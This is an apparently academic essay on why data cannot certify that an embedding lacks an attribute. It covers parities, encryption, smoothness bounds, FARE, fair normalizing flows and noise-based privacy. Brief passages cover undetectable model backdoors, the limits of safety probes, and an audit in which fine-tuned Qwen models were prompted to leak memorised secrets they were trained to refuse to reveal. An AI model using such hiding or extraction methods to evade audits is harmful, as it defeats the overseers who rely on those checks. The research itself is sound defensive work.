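Two hypothetical worlds each have a balanced binary attribute and a representation that almost never gives two people the same vector, as is typical of continuous activations. In the coin world, each person's attribute is a fresh coin toss, independent of their vector. In the table world, someone tossed a coin for every possible vector before collecting any data and recorded the results in a table. Each person's attribute is the table's entry for their vector.

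The vector carries 0 bits about the attribute in the coin world and 1 bit in the table world, where anyone who has the table can read the attribute without error. But a sample of $n$ people with $n$ different vectors has the same distribution in both worlds, because the labels are $n$ independent coin tosses either way. No test can therefore distinguish the two worlds from such a sample, however much computing power it uses.

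Only a repeated vector could give the table away. If there are $M$ equally likely vectors, the chance that a sample of $n$ contains a repeat is at most $n^2/2M$. For any test that sometimes returns the verdict "absent", and averaging over all possible tables,

$$\Pr_{\text{table}}[\text{absent}]\;\ge\;\Pr_{\text{coin}}[\text{absent}]-\frac{n^2}{2M}.$$

With a million examples and 100-bit vectors, the last term is about $4\times10^{-19}$, and real embeddings are much longer. A test that correctly certifies absence in 95% of coin-world samples therefore also certifies it, wrongly, in 95% of table-world samples.

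Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, proves a general version for confidence intervals for the probability that a person with a given vector has the attribute. The intervals must be valid for every possible distribution. When vectors never repeat, such an interval must contain the label itself, 0 or 1, as often as it is required to contain the probability. Suppose the true probability is 0.5 for everyone. A 90% interval must then contain both 0 and 1 at least 80% of the time, and its average length is at least 0.9, whereas a useful interval would be a narrow range around 0.5. A tester could do as well without any data by reporting the whole range from 0 to 1 nine times out of ten and an empty interval otherwise.

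This limit doesn't shrink as the sample grows, and it applies even when the true distribution is very simple, because a method that is valid for every distribution must allow for the table. Unlabelled vectors don't help. Lee and Barber (2021) show in *Distribution-free inference for regression* that the limit stays the same even if the tester knows the exact distribution of the vectors, because all the uncertainty is about the labels.

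The limit no longer applies once a sample contains enough pairs of people with the same vector. Such pairs always share the attribute in the table world but only half the time in the coin world, so we can use them to tell the two worlds apart. A sample of $n$ people contains about $n^2/2$ pairs, so precise assumption-free intervals become possible once the number of vectors that account for most of the probability is well below $n^2$, even if the sample includes only a minority of those vectors. With 100,000 people, that means well below 10 billion vectors. A heavily rounded embedding might have that few, but an ordinary one will not.

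Presence claims are unaffected, because a tester can measure a given decoder's accuracy on new people in either world. Without assumptions, data can establish a lower bound on the best decoder's accuracy, but not an upper bound below 100%.

The argument concerns adversaries who know more than the labelled sample shows. Someone with only $n$ examples from the table world cannot predict the attribute of anyone outside those examples. Devroye and Lugosi (1995) describe a similar result, that for any learning method and sample size there is a distribution on which a perfect classifier exists but the learned one still makes errors at a constant rate. An absence claim therefore still holds if it is limited to attackers with few labels and no other knowledge, but it fails against someone who has the table, perhaps because they built the encoder.

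Some learning methods approach the best possible accuracy on every distribution as the data grow, but *Slow Rates of Convergence* (Devroye, Györfi and Lugosi, 1996) explains that none does so at a rate that holds for all distributions. *The estimation problem of minimum mean squared error* (Devroye, Schäfer and colleagues, 2003) shows that, for squared error, the same problem affects estimating the best achievable error directly, without first finding a good decoder. A decoder whose score stays at chance up to a million labels could still start to improve at ten million.

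### Why estimates of mutual information do not help

A better-known result limits how much information anyone can prove is present. McAllester and Stratos (2020), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, consider any procedure that computes a lower bound on mutual information from $N$ examples and is right at least 99% of the time, whatever the distribution. They prove that, with probability at least 96%, the bound it reports is no more than

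$$2\ln N+5\ \text{nats},$$

where a nat is about 1.44 bits. For a million examples this is 47 bits. The proof also relies on the lack of repeats. If none of the rarer values in a sample occurs twice, the sample could have come from a distribution with only some multiple of $N^2$ possible values, whose entropy is not much more than $2\ln N$.

The 47-bit limit matters for an attribute such as the full text of a prompt, which can carry hundreds of bits. A binary attribute carries at most one bit, well below the limit, so a good probe can prove that most of that bit is present. Claiming that the attribute is absent requires an upper bound below one bit, which the two-worlds argument rules out.

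The paper also finds an error in the proof behind MINE, a popular method that trains a neural network to estimate mutual information. The proof had seemed to guarantee accurate estimates from moderately sized samples. MINE maximises a lower bound on mutual information, so a low estimate may only mean that its network missed information that a probe can also miss.

McAllester and Stratos suggest estimating two entropies separately and subtracting one from the other. The difference is generally neither an upper nor a lower bound. For a binary attribute, the group sizes give the first entropy almost exactly, so the difference is a lower bound, like the one from an ordinary probe.

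### Continuous side information

Presence claims about conditional leakage also cannot be proved without assumptions when the side information is continuous. If a recipient knows a yes-or-no diagnosis, a tester can look for leakage among patients with the same diagnosis. But if the recipient knows an exact laboratory value, or has a second embedding, that no two patients share, the tester has no group of matching patients to compare.

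The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives a theorem about testing for conditional leakage when the side information is continuous. If a test's false alarm rate is at most 5% for every distribution without conditional leakage, the test also raises the alarm at most 5% of the time when there is leakage. This is because a proof of conditional leakage has to show that the side information does not already determine whatever the embedding seems to add. That is an absence claim about the side information, where a table could be hidden. For example, *Sequential Kernel-based Conditional Independence Testing via Adaptive Betting* (2026) points out that the relevant signal could be in the lower-order bits of the conditioning variable.

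*Conditional Independence Is Not (Quite) Pointwise Testable* (Sutherland, 2026) examines a weaker requirement, under which the false alarm rate only has to settle at 5% or below as the sample grows, separately for each distribution. Every test that meets this requirement is still almost useless against some kinds of leakage. However, Sutherland constructs one that detects every kind with a probability at least slightly above 5%, and that becomes certain to detect leakage above a chosen strength as the sample grows. The theorem does not apply to the conditional probing of Hewitt and colleagues, because their claim covers only one class of decoders and does not depend on what the side information would reveal to a better one.

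### A simple decoder that is hard to find

A table with an entry for every vector is an extreme way to store an attribute. A tester might reasonably assume that the attribute, if present, follows a rule that a small network could compute. Even if that assumption is correct, training is not guaranteed to find the rule.

Suppose the representation has $d=4{,}096$ coordinates, each independently $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and the attribute is the product of $k$ of them. This is called a parity, because the product depends on whether the number of minus signs is even or odd. For $k=3$,

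$$y=x_a\,x_b\,x_c.$$

The pair $(v,zv)$ that remained after linear erasure was a parity of two coordinates.

Multiplying the parity $y$ by any other product of distinct coordinates cancels the coordinates they share, since $x_a^2=1$, but leaves at least one. That coordinate averages zero independently of the rest, so $y$ has zero covariance with every product except its own. A polynomial of degree below $k$ is a weighted sum of products of fewer than $k$ coordinates, so it also has zero covariance with $y$. Therefore, for $k=3$, no linear or quadratic decoder can beat a constant prediction under any convex loss. Knowing only two of the three coordinates does not help predict $y$ either.

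A network with three hidden units can read the attribute perfectly. Let $s=x_a+x_b+x_c$, which is $-3$, $-1$, $1$ or $3$. The network computes

$$y=-1+\max(0,s+3)-2\max(0,s+1)+2\max(0,s-1),$$

which gives $-1$, $+1$, $-1$ and $+1$ for those four sums, as required. The usable information for networks with one hidden layer is therefore a full bit.

Building this network requires knowing which three coordinates to add. The difficulty is searching the roughly 11.4 billion possible triples, because in principle very few labels are enough to identify the right one. Each labelled example rules out half of the wrong triples on average, so after 50 examples the chance that any wrong triple still fits is about one in 100,000.

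### What gradient descent does with a parity

Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, trained networks on parities of two to four coordinates out of 10, 20 or 30. They tried 15 network configurations with many batch sizes, starting points and loss functions. For every combination, at least one learning rate led to perfect accuracy within 100,000 steps in at least 5 of 25 trials.

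Gradient descent does better here than random guessing because the gradient contains a little information about which coordinates are in the secret triple. For a hidden unit whose weights all start equal, the label-dependent part of the gradient for weight $i$ is an average of $y\,x_i\,h(x)$, where $h$ depends only on the sum of the coordinates. If coordinate $i$ is in the triple, $y\,x_i$ is the product of the other two coordinates in it; otherwise, it is a product of four coordinates. $h$ usually correlates differently with products of two and products of four, so the gradient is slightly different for the three relevant weights. Barak and colleagues show that training gradually amplifies this difference.

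With 4,096 coordinates, the gradient gives only a very weak signal about which triple is correct. Since $h$ treats all 8.4 million pairs of coordinates alike, it has the same correlation with each pair's product. The squares of these correlations sum to at most 1 (if $h$ is scaled to have a mean square of 1), so each correlation is at most about 1/2,900 in size. A single gradient would have to average over more than 8 million labelled examples before a correlation that small matched the sampling noise, although 50 examples are enough in principle to identify the triple.

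If the gradient contains a fixed amount of noise, learning a parity of $k$ out of $n$ coordinates takes at least $n^{\Omega(k)}$ steps on any architecture, a power of $n$ that grows in proportion to $k$. A very wide network can take fewer steps. *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (2026) describes one with a separate subnetwork for every product of $k-1$ coordinates, so a single gradient is enough to identify the parity. For $k=3$ and $n=4{,}096$, this requires about 25 million hidden units. A single suitable hidden unit can also be enough if the gradient is sufficiently precise.

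Published experiments are much smaller. For example, *Egalitarian Gradient Descent* (2025) uses three out of 100 coordinates, which gives 161,700 triples, about 70,000 times fewer than three out of 4,096. Barak and colleagues found that the number of steps grew faster than the initial trend as they added coordinates, so extrapolating from small cases would underestimate how hard large ones are.

A failed training run also gives little sign of how close it came to succeeding. In most of the experiments, accuracy stayed near chance for a long time and then rose abruptly. For one idealised network, Barak and colleagues prove that the error stays at 49% or more for nearly all the time before the network learns the parity. A tester who stopped during that period would report that the decoder had failed.

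Training can still fail when the loss function has no bad local minima. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) describes a type of network that can compute the parity of all $n$ input bits and whose loss has no bad local minima. But from one half-trained state, every downward path starts out flat to order at least $n/2$, so gradient descent has almost no slope to follow.

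These lower bounds apply to one training method, and an attacker can use another. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) stresses that they cover noisy gradient descent on averages, while the raw examples can contain exact information that averages lose. If the parity uses three coordinates, an ordinary computer can check all 11 billion triples against 50 examples in minutes. If it uses ten, there are about $4\times10^{29}$ combinations, too many to check, but the attacker can rewrite $+1$ and $-1$ as 0 and 1, which turns each labelled example into a linear equation in arithmetic where $1+1=0$. With slightly more than 4,096 examples, the attacker can solve these equations by Gaussian elimination, however many coordinates the parity uses.

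The shortcut fails if even a small share of the labels are wrong. Computer scientists conjecture that every method then needs about as many steps as gradient descent, and Barak and colleagues note that some encryption schemes rely on this conjecture. For large parities with noisy labels, an attacker is therefore limited by computing time, not just by the choice of training method.

### Encrypted attributes

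With encryption, an attribute can be fully determined by the vector and unreadable to every efficient decoder. A pseudorandom function $F_K$ takes a secret key $K$ and a string of bits, and returns a bit that looks random to anyone without the key. For each person, an encoder draws a fresh random string $r$ and releases the vector

$$\big(r,\;\;z\oplus F_K(r)\big),$$

where $z$ is the attribute and $\oplus$ is exclusive-or. Anyone with the key can compute $F_K(r)$ and recover $z$. Since the key is fixed, the vector determines the attribute, and the mutual information is one bit.

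Suppose someone without the key trained a decoder that recovered $z$ for new people 60% of the time. Combined with the last bit of the vector, its guesses would predict $F_K(r)$ for new strings with the same accuracy. Nobody can predict a truly random function on a new string more than half the time, so this decoder would give an efficient test for telling $F_K$ from a random function. By definition, no such test exists if $F_K$ is a secure pseudorandom function. The argument applies to every method that runs in feasible time, including neural networks of any architecture.

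The encrypted vector poses the same problem as the table world, but with a 128-bit key in place of the huge table. A tester therefore cannot avoid the problem by assuming that the right decoder is small and fast.

| How the vector stores the attribute | Labels that identify the decoder in principle | Size of the decoder | Cost of finding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random table | about one per possible vector | an entry for every vector | collecting the labels |
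| Parity of 3 of 4,096 coordinates | about 50 | three hidden units | 11 billion triples, minutes for a direct search |
| Encryption with a 128-bit key | about 150 | a small program containing the key | $2^{128}$ keys, infeasible by any known method |

An adversary with few labels cannot read the table, one that relies on gradient descent may miss the parity, and one with limited computing time cannot break the encryption, but an omniscient adversary can read all three.

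Finzi and colleagues measure information by the best compression that a program can achieve within a time limit. Like usable information, this measure does not reflect how hard it is to find the key, because the time limit applies only to running the program, not to searching for it. A program with the key built in therefore still counts.

Nobody has proved that pseudorandom functions exist. They cannot exist if P = NP, which would mean that computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. Whether P = NP was still an open question in late November 2026, when *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous to publish* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) described the risk to everything that depends on encryption. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs on November 23 that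 VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP long regarded by researchers as a warm-up for it. Even a proof of P ≠ NP would not establish that encryption is secure, because encryption needs problems that are hard for almost every key, not only in the worst case.

The argument applies to a recipient who has the vectors but not the network. Someone with the network might find the key in its weights, or read the attribute from a layer before the encryption. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) applies a similar argument to probes on a network's activations, but offers only a conjecture about someone with full access to the network. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues find a similar gap for hidden backdoors in *Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation*. Some backdoors can be detected with unlimited computation but, under cryptographic assumptions, not with feasible computation,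 while simpler classes of model allow efficient detection.

### Checking a leak and certifying that there is none

Feng and Stiller (2026), in *Checking Leakage Witnesses Versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage*, study the same imbalance between finding a leak and ruling one out, but for prompts and outputs rather than activations. They ask whether any prompt in a specified set makes a language model print a secret, so ruling out a leak means making a claim about every prompt in that set, not every decoder.

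Anyone can check a leaking prompt by running the model once, but deciding whether one exists is NP-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem whose solutions are quick to check. To prove this, Feng and Stiller turn a logical formula into a model that prints the secret exactly when the prompt describes a way to make the formula true. For such a model, certifying that no prompt leaks the secret means proving that nothing makes the formula true. This problem is co-NP-complete, so unless NP = co-NP, no proof system gives every safe model a short proof of safety that a computer can check quickly.

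How hard certification is depends on the model's structure. The paper gives an efficient certification method for simplified attention models in which each position first combines information from a short stretch of text, and a single attention head then combines the results from all positions. With two layers that each attend to the whole text, certification is co-NP-complete. A related result about running time assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long certain logic problems must take to solve. Science Official's *OpenAI Claims AI Disproved 30-Year-Old Computer Science Assumption* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced in October 2026 that its models had disproved the hypothesis, and that independent researchers were then examining the claim. The completeness results do not depend on the hypothesis.

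Feng and Stiller fine-tuned Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B to memorise invented 16-character secrets and then to refuse to reveal them. They built 4,096 prompts for each secret by combining eight options for each of four parts, such as the role and the request. They ran every prompt on 48 pairs of a secret and a model version. In 30 of these pairs, at least one prompt leaked the secret.

An auditor who tried a random 256 of the 4,096 prompts would, on average, find no leaks in 41% of those 30 pairs. Most of these misses come from 13 pairs in which at most seven prompts leaked. When only one prompt leaks, the auditor would have to try 3,892 prompts for a 95% chance of finding it. Choosing prompts that resembled earlier successes found many more leaking prompts per pair, but it still missed every leak in about 43% of the pairs, because the auditor has no success to work from until the first leak is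 found.

The verdict also depended on details an auditor might ignore. When the researchers ran the prompts in batches of eight instead of one at a time, one more pair leaked. A separate automated search, which could write its own prompts, extracted a secret that none of the 4,096 prompts had revealed when run one at a time.

Feng and Stiller could measure how much a partial audit misses because their set of prompts was finite and they ran all of it. Someone who tests decoders can't measure what they miss in this way, because no one can run every network with 100 hidden units.

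### Does ordinary training hide attributes this well?

One objection is that these are worst cases. Someone constructed the table, the parity and the encryption to defeat decoders, and nothing about training a network to predict words or recognise faces would favour similar encodings. *The Probe Paradigm* (Rege, 2024) proves severe limits on probing, but these too are for the worst case.

There is good reason to take the reply seriously. The parity is hard to learn because its coordinates are independent and exactly balanced, which real activations are not. Suppose each coordinate averages 0.5 instead of 0. Each of the three relevant coordinates then has a covariance of

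$$0.5^2-0.5^4\approx0.19$$

with the attribute, while every other coordinate has none. About 2,000 labelled examples are enough to pick out the three. Barak and colleagues cite several studies in which networks learn parities efficiently because the inputs are favourable in some such way. They also cite evidence that networks learn slowly varying functions before rapidly varying ones, which makes a network less likely to rely on something as irregular as a large parity.

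A network's later layers must also be able to read whatever they use, which is part of the argument for the linear representation hypothesis. However, this argument doesn't apply to attributes that the network retains but doesn't use. For example, it can be possible to recover the prompt from a language model's activations whether or not later layers need all of it.

*Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* (2026) proves that a system that writes one token at a time, with only a small private memory, cannot produce pseudorandom text or fresh public-key ciphertexts. This suggests that language models may not be able to write well-encrypted text on their own. The theorem doesn't apply to the vectors a custodian would release, because a layer with thousands of activations has plenty of room for a ciphertext.

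The reply is weakest for representations that someone has edited or trained to defeat decoders. Training against a linear adversary moved "country" into a nonlinear encoding, and erasers remove the simple clues that would lead an attacker to a complicated pattern. Hiding an attribute is also easier than finding it, because the encoder can multiply the attribute by two other coordinates in one step, while the attacker has to work out which two it used.

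Once the adversary fails to recover an attribute, the training penalty no longer makes the encoder hide it any better. This may be why a probe with a single hidden layer could still recover "country". A tester should therefore use decoders much stronger than the ones the encoder was trained or edited to defeat.

If some erased representations still contained attributes in forms that ordinary networks, support vector machines and nearest-neighbour decoders could not read, researchers would have counted those cases as successful erasures. The record of past leaks would therefore look the same whether or not such cases exist. This limits how much the record supports the reply, even though these decoders found nearly all the leaks in it.

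When many strong and varied decoders fail on a representation that nobody designed to resist them, it is reasonable to believe that a typical attacker would fail too. This belief rests on a judgement about how networks tend to store information, which a proof would have to replace with an explicit assumption. One candidate is that similar vectors are similarly likely to have the attribute. This assumption would rule out the random table, and a smoothness condition of this general kind underlies Barron's bound on how well small networks can approximate a function. But the assumption would not rule out the parity, which three hidden units can compute exactly, so a guarantee based on smoothness must still specify how the decoder was found.

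## Assumptions that extend a guarantee to all decoders

A labelled sample cannot rule out the random table of the two-worlds argument, so a proof about every decoder has to rule it out another way. Researchers have assumed that the best decoder varies smoothly, limited the representation to a few values, worked with known distributions, or added noise.

### A smooth best decoder

Diaz and colleagues proved a theorem about when the failure of a finite adversary implies that every adversary would fail. If the attribute is coded as $+1$ or $-1$, and $\eta(r)$ is its average value among people with representation $r$, then $\eta$ is the best possible decoder under squared error. In the table world, $\eta$ jumps between $-1$ and $+1$ from one vector to the next.

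The theorem limits such jumps through the Barron constant, named after the statistician Andrew Barron. A smooth function can be written as a sum of waves, and the constant adds up the sizes of these waves, each multiplied by its frequency:

$$C_\eta=\frac{1}{(2\pi)^{q/2}}\int\|\omega\|\,|\hat\eta(\omega)|\,d\omega.$$

Here $q$ is the number of activations, and $\hat\eta(\omega)$ is the Fourier transform of $\eta$, which gives the size of the wave with frequency $\omega$. Slowly varying decoders have small constants. The decoder's slope never exceeds the constant.

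Let $D$ be the largest distance between two representations, and let $B=D\,C_\eta$. Let $\hat L_k$ be the lowest squared error that any network with one hidden layer of $k$ units reaches on $n$ labelled examples, and $L^*$ the lowest expected squared error of any function at all. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\hat L_k-L^*\;\le\;C_0\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}+\frac{C_1}{k}+\frac{C_2}{\sqrt k},$$

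where $C_0\le(2+B)^2$, $C_1\le B^2$ and $C_2\le4B$.

By a 1993 theorem of Barron's, some network with $k$ hidden units differs from $\eta$ by at most $B/\sqrt k$ in root mean square, which accounts for the last two terms. That network's error on the sample is close to its expected error, which accounts for the first term. The trained network has the lowest error on the sample, so its error there is no higher than that of Barron's network. If the trained network's error is high, $L^*$ must therefore be high too.

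The theorem also requires the two groups' densities to cover the same bounded region and have a smooth ratio. A custodian can ensure this by adding a little noise and cutting off extreme values, but the less noise they add, the larger the Barron constant can be.

Diaz and colleagues work through an example in which the representation is a single number. It is normally distributed with variance 1 around $\mu$ in one group and around $-\mu$ in the other, cut off at $-3$ and $3$, and the groups are equally large. The best decoder is $\tanh(\mu r)$, its Barron constant is $\mu$, and $B=6\mu$. With $\mu=0.1$, 100,000 examples, 1,000 hidden units and 99% confidence, the three terms are

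$$0.032+0.0004+0.076\approx0.11.$$

Always predicting zero gives a squared error of 1, and the best decoder's error is about 0.99. If a trained network has an error of 0.99, the theorem implies that no decoder's error is below 0.88. For a balanced attribute, accuracy is at most $\tfrac12(1+\sqrt{1-L^*})$, where $L^*$ is the lowest squared error of any decoder, so no decoder can be more than 67% accurate. The best decoder's actual accuracy is 54%.

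In this example, however, the smoothness assumption alone gives a better result than the theorem. A slope of at most $C_\eta$ means that $\eta$ varies by at most $B=0.6$ over the whole region. Its average is zero because the groups are equally large, so its mean square is at most $0.3^2=0.09$. No decoder can therefore have an error below 0.91 or an accuracy above 65%. Showing this doesn't require training a network, because assuming such a small $C_\eta$ already assumes most of the conclusion.

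The theorem is more useful when $B$ is 2 or more, because the slope alone then rules out nothing. The table gives the network and sample sizes that bring the gap to about 0.1 with 99% confidence, if sampling error and network size each account for half the gap.

| $B$ | Hidden units | Labelled examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2,300 | 42,000 |
| 2 | 26,000 | 240,000 |
| 10 | 640,000 | 19 million |
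| 100 | 64 million | 100 billion |

Even if one source of error could use up the whole gap, the last row would require 16 million units or 25 billion examples. $B = 100$ is not extreme for a real embedding. With 768 activations of variance 1, two vectors typically lie about 39 apart, so $B$ reaches 100 once the Barron constant is about 2.5. This constant is a property of the unknown best decoder, so a custodian cannot measure it and has to assume a value.

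The theorem requires the network with the lowest loss on the sample, which Diaz and colleagues note is NP-hard to find in general. For their one-number example, they trained more than 500 networks and kept the best, whose loss is probably close enough to the minimum.

For a parity of three coordinates out of 4,096, the lowest loss is essentially zero, but gradient descent may stay near a loss of 1. An auditor who put that higher loss into the theorem would wrongly conclude that a perfectly readable attribute was absent.

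### A representation with few possible values

If the representation can take only a limited number of values, training is no longer an obstacle, because the best decoder on a sample is a table of the average attribute for each value, which anyone can compute exactly. For this case, Diaz and colleagues prove a bound on the gap of $2\sqrt{2\ln(1/\delta)/n}$ without assuming smoothness. With 100,000 examples and 99% confidence, the bound is about 0.02, regardless of the number of values. But if there are so many values that almost every example has its own, the table fits the sample perfectly, with zero loss, and the bound is uninformative.

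Jovanović and colleagues build representations of this kind with FARE, which uses a decision tree to apply a series of tests to each person's record and place the person in one of $k$ cells. Everyone in a cell receives the same vector, made up of the cell's typical values. In a six-cell tree trained on US census data, one cell contained everyone over 24 who had at least a bachelor's degree and worked in management, business or science.

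Training chooses questions that separate the task labels but leave each cell with a similar mix of the protected groups. A certificate then limits what any recipient can do with the cells:

1. Estimate each group's share of the population, with a margin for sampling error.
2. In each cell, count the members of each group among people who played no part in training the tree. Compute the largest share of either group that is compatible with those counts.
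3. Using these upper limits, compute the accuracy of an adversary who always guesses the likelier group. Average it over another set of people and add a margin for error in the average.

The result is a 95% confidence upper bound on any decoder's balanced accuracy. Through the total variation formula, it also limits how much any yes-or-no classifier's rate of "yes" can differ between the groups. The procedure requires the people counted to be an independent sample from the population the claim covers, but it requires no assumptions about the shape of the distribution or the recipient's decoder. Counting only people with a given task label would certify a limit on conditional leakage for recipients who know that label.

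On health records with age as the protected attribute, one representation allowed 79.3% accuracy on the task. A small network trained for the task gave positive predictions 26.2 percentage points more often for one age group than for the other. The certificate limited this gap to 39.1 points for any decoder. Up to sampling error, the best possible decoder therefore identifies the age group with a balanced accuracy between 63.1% and 69.6%.

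Jovanović and colleagues also trained 24 other classifiers on this representation and designed half of them to discriminate. Some were more unfair than the first network, but none exceeded the certified bound.

The certificate can look much looser when the recipient has an unrelated task. For one new task on the health records, a classifier's measured gap was at most 5 points, but the certificate was 57 points. Not all of this difference is looseness, because the certificate also has to cover recipients trying to infer age.

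Such a representation is coarse, which limits its uses. If a custodian divides 100,000 people for step 2 equally among 100 cells, the sampling margins keep the certified balanced accuracy at about 55.5% or more, even if the attribute is independent of the cells. More cells would raise that figure, but 100 cells can convey at most 6.6 bits about each person. This was enough for the census and health tasks, where the best accuracy from the cells was within 1.5 points of the accuracy from the full records. It would not be enough for an embedding that a search engine or a language model has to use.

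The 95% also applies to only one encoder. A custodian who certifies 50 encoders on the same people and releases the one that looks best has to correct for that selection.

### Encoders with known densities

Balunović, Ruoss and Vechev (2021), in *Fair Normalizing Flows*, keep continuous vectors and instead assume that the custodian knows the distribution of the original data in each group. An ordinary neural network can send many inputs to the same vector, which makes the density of its output intractable to compute. They therefore use normalizing flows, networks built so that every step can be inverted. Each group $a$ has its own flow $f_a$, and the density of the released vector $z$ follows from the density $p_a$ of the original data:

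$$\log p_{Z_a}(z)=\log p_a\big(f_a^{-1}(z)\big)+\log\left|\det\frac{\partial f_a^{-1}(z)}{\partial z}\right|.$$

The determinant accounts for how much the flow stretches or compresses space near $z$. Knowing both densities, the custodian can run the optimal adversary and measure its accuracy on samples. Training makes the two densities as similar as possible while keeping the task label predictable from the representation.

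For categorical data, researchers have proved which invertible encoders bring the groups closest together. The custodian ranks the possible records in each group from most to least common, then gives records with the same rank the same code. A code then shows how common a record is within its group, but reveals the group only where the two groups' probabilities for that rank differ. Records with the same rank may have different task labels, so the researchers give up some of this protection to keep the task accurate.

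On a census dataset, they compared their method with three that use adversarial training.

| Method | Task accuracy | Attribute, decoders like those in training | Attribute, other decoders | Bound for any decoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial Forgetting | 85.99% | 66.68% | 74.50% | none |
| MaxEnt-ARL | 85.90% | 50.00% | 85.18% | none |
| LAFTR | 86.09% | 72.05% | 84.58% | none |
| Fair Normalizing Flows | 84.43% | not applicable | 59.56% | 61.12% |

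The bound is tight here, and task accuracy falls by less than two points. Accuracy falls more where the task and the attribute are closely related. On a crime dataset, for example, reducing the total variation distance from 1.00 to 0.23 lowered task accuracy from 85% to 69%.

The 61.12% bound is proven only for the densities that Balunović and colleagues estimated from data. If each estimate is within a total variation distance of 0.1 of the true density, the bound rises to 71.12%. They could not compute how far off their estimates were, so they trained networks on the real data and found that none exceeded the bound, which is again evidence only about the decoders they tried. A custodian cannot establish the error from the sample alone without assumptions such as smoothness. Jovanović and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the flows, later gave this limitation as a reason for developing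 FARE.

The custodian must also know each person's group to choose the right flow. The guarantee covers only recipients who see just the vector. A recipient who also has both flows can recover two candidate records from a released vector, one for each group. If the recipient knows something about the person, such as their occupation, that fits only one candidate, they can identify the person's group.

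### Adding noise

Noise limits every decoder without any knowledge of the data's distribution. Suppose a custodian shortens every vector to a length of at most 1 and adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each activation. Pick one person from each group, and toss a coin to decide whose noisy vector to release. Even an adversary who knows both original vectors has to tell apart two noise clouds whose centres are at most 2 apart, and no method can do so with an accuracy above

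$$\Phi(1/\sigma),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. An adversary who doesn't know the original vectors can do no better. With $\sigma=8$, the limit is 55%.

The same limit applies to every other attribute with two equally common values. For example, if half of the patients have a disease, the recipient can't diagnose it from a single vector with more than 55% accuracy. The recipient can still estimate usable averages over thousands of people, but can't make usable predictions about any one of them.

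Differential privacy has the same difficulty. It requires that changing one person's data never changes the probability of any output by more than a factor of $e^\varepsilon$. If a custodian applies it to each vector separately, it limits accuracy on a balanced attribute to $e^\varepsilon/(1+e^\varepsilon)$, or 73% at $\varepsilon=1$. Hwang, Li and Maeng (2026), in *Spectrum-Aware Bounds on Invertibility for Privacy-Enhancing Instance Encoding*, cite a proof by Carlini and others that encodings of individual records cannot be both strongly indistinguishable and useful. Better conversions from $\varepsilon$ to concrete risks can avoid some unnecessary noise. Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy*, argue that earlier conversions were too pessimistic and inconsistent with one another.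 For all three risks, they derive bounds of the same form that account for how well an attacker could guess without the release.

A weaker aim is to stop recipients from reconstructing the whole input. Maeng, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Bounding the Invertibility of Privacy-preserving Instance Encoding using Fisher Information*, add Gaussian noise to an encoder's output and prove a lower limit on the average reconstruction error of any attack. Let $J$ be the encoder's Jacobian, which measures how its output responds to small changes in an input with $d$ numbers. Let $F=\mathbb E[J^\top J]/\sigma^2$, and let $S$ measure how sharply the distribution of inputs already narrows down an attacker's guess. Then

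$$\frac1d\,\mathbb E\|\hat x-x\|^2\;\ge\;\frac{d}{\mathrm{tr}(F)+\mathrm{tr}(S)}.$$

The method was tested on an image classifier whose early layers run on the user's device and send noisy activations to a server. Without noise, the classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, was 92.70%. At two noise levels, networks adapted to the noise had accuracies between 57.97% and 92.35%, with the largest losses when the device ran only the first layer. Without that adaptation, accuracy was between 10.14% and 78.48%, compared with 10% for guessing.

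Hwang and colleagues improve the limit by treating each direction of the input separately:

$$\frac1d\,\mathbb E\|\hat x-x\|^2\;\ge\;\frac1d\,\mathrm{tr}\big((F+S)^{-1}\big).$$

Suppose the encoder transmits two directions, one strongly ($F=99$) and the other weakly ($F=1$), and the attacker's prior knowledge is negligible. The earlier formula gives a limit of $2/100=0.02$. The new one gives $\tfrac12(1/99+1)\approx0.51$, because an accurate value for one direction doesn't help to recover the other. The best attack exactly matched the new limit when the inputs were normally distributed and the encoders were linear. Attacks on deep, trained encoders did considerably worse than the limit allows, so either the limit is loose or better attacks exist.

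The new limit can also cover noiseless encoders if they completely ignore some directions of the input. In practice, the researchers treat a direction as ignored when its strength is below one ten-thousandth of the strongest. This raises the reported limit, but the limit is no longer proven to hold against an omniscient adversary, who could amplify a faint signal that no noise hides.

Both limits depend on an estimate of $S$, the attacker's prior knowledge. When Maeng and colleagues used images with very little smoothing, an attack did better than the calculated limit, probably because they had underestimated $S$. Hwang and colleagues estimated $S$ with a well-trained image generator, and none of their attacks did better than the limit.

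Neither limit protects a particular attribute. Releasing only a person's gender would make their photograph almost impossible to reconstruct, but it would reveal their gender completely. Maeng and colleagues leave attacks on such properties to future work. Hwang and colleagues extend their result to other measures of similarity, but only those that are smooth functions of the input, which excludes yes-or-no attributes.

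The most favourable recent figures are for a different kind of release, a model trained with noisy updates. *From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features* (Bourne and Allison, 2026) bounds how well anyone can reconstruct a training photograph from such a model. On CelebA at $\varepsilon=16$, every attack's root-mean-square error is at least 51.3% of the error from guessing the average image, with 95% confidence in the estimate behind the bound. The model was 96.1% accurate, about one point below one trained without noise.

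The loss is small because each noisy update combines many people's data. The guarantee covers people in the training set but not anyone whose vector a custodian later releases. It also holds only on average, and Bourne and Allison's attack reconstructed some individual photographs more accurately than the bound.

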